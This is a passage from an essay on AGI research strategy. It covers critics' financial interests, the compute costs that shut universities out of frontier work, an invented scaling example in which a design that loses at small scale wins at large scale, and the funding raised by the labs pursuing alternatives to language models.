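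Critics have interests too. LeCun, Sutton and Silver run companies that will be worth far more if language models fall short, and Chollet co-founded one, Ndea, that works on program synthesis. Marcus has a large audience because he is a well-known sceptic. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they do make statements that go against the speaker's own interest more valuable as evidence. Examples are Altman's remark about a missing architecture and Chollet's admission that AGI now looks closer than he had thought.

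Money also affects which ideas get a fair test. AAAI says that researchers increasingly work for companies because companies have the hardware. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much, three of them without much success. A university laboratory has to test a new design on a tiny scale and hope that the result carries over to larger models.

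A new design that does worse than the established one at small scale may do better at large scale. As an invented example, suppose that with computing power $C$ the established design has a remaining error of $C^{-0.05}$ and the new design has an error of $1.5\,C^{-0.08}$. At $C = 10^4$ the established design has the lower error, 0.63 against 0.72. The two errors are equal at about $C = 740{,}000$, and at $C = 10^8$ the new design has the lower error, 0.34 against 0.40. A laboratory that could afford only the small experiment would drop the better design. Most designs that do worse at small scale presumably do worse at large scale too, but academics often have no way to find out which ones are exceptions.

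In the same 2024 interview, Chollet claimed that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He said that OpenAI's success had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had drawn money and people away from everything else. The laboratories clearly did stop publishing their best research. OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, training data and training method.

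In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people were betting on agents trained from scratch on harder and harder tasks. DeepMind and OpenAI both put a lot of work into this approach, which produced superhuman players of particular games but no general intelligence. Pretraining was less popular then, but it won because it worked better. Developers have since gone back to agents, but they now start from a pretrained model.

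Chollet's estimate also seems too high if Patel is right about 2030. A delay of five to ten years would mean that, without OpenAI, somebody would have built AGI between 2020 and 2025, and it's hard to think of a research programme from 2019 that was on course for that. The claim is easier to defend if AGI is still decades away, or if the delay is a year or two.

### What the rivals have raised

Companies pursuing the alternatives are no longer short of money by ordinary standards. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, slightly less than Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1 billion from investors including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* confirms that AMD took part in this round and an earlier one. Together the three companies have raised a little over $3 billion,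 which by Second Thoughts' estimate might pay for one cutting-edge language model.

Investors can back a company without believing it will succeed. Suppose an investor buys into Ineffable at its $5 billion valuation and thinks the company would be worth $1 trillion if its superlearner worked and nothing otherwise. Ignoring later share issues, the investment breaks even on average if the chance of success is 0.5%. Some backers also have reasons unrelated to AGI. World Labs already sells a tool for making three-dimensional scenes, and AMD and Nvidia can sell chips to whichever companies succeed.

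The same caution applies to the far larger sums behind language models, although a great many people already pay for those companies' products. Investors in the 1980s could also point to paying customers, and the market for Lisp machines still collapsed within a few years. But $1 billion does pay for an experiment that no university could run. If AMI Labs or Ineffable spends it on one large training run and publishes the result, researchers will learn more from that than from the company's valuation.
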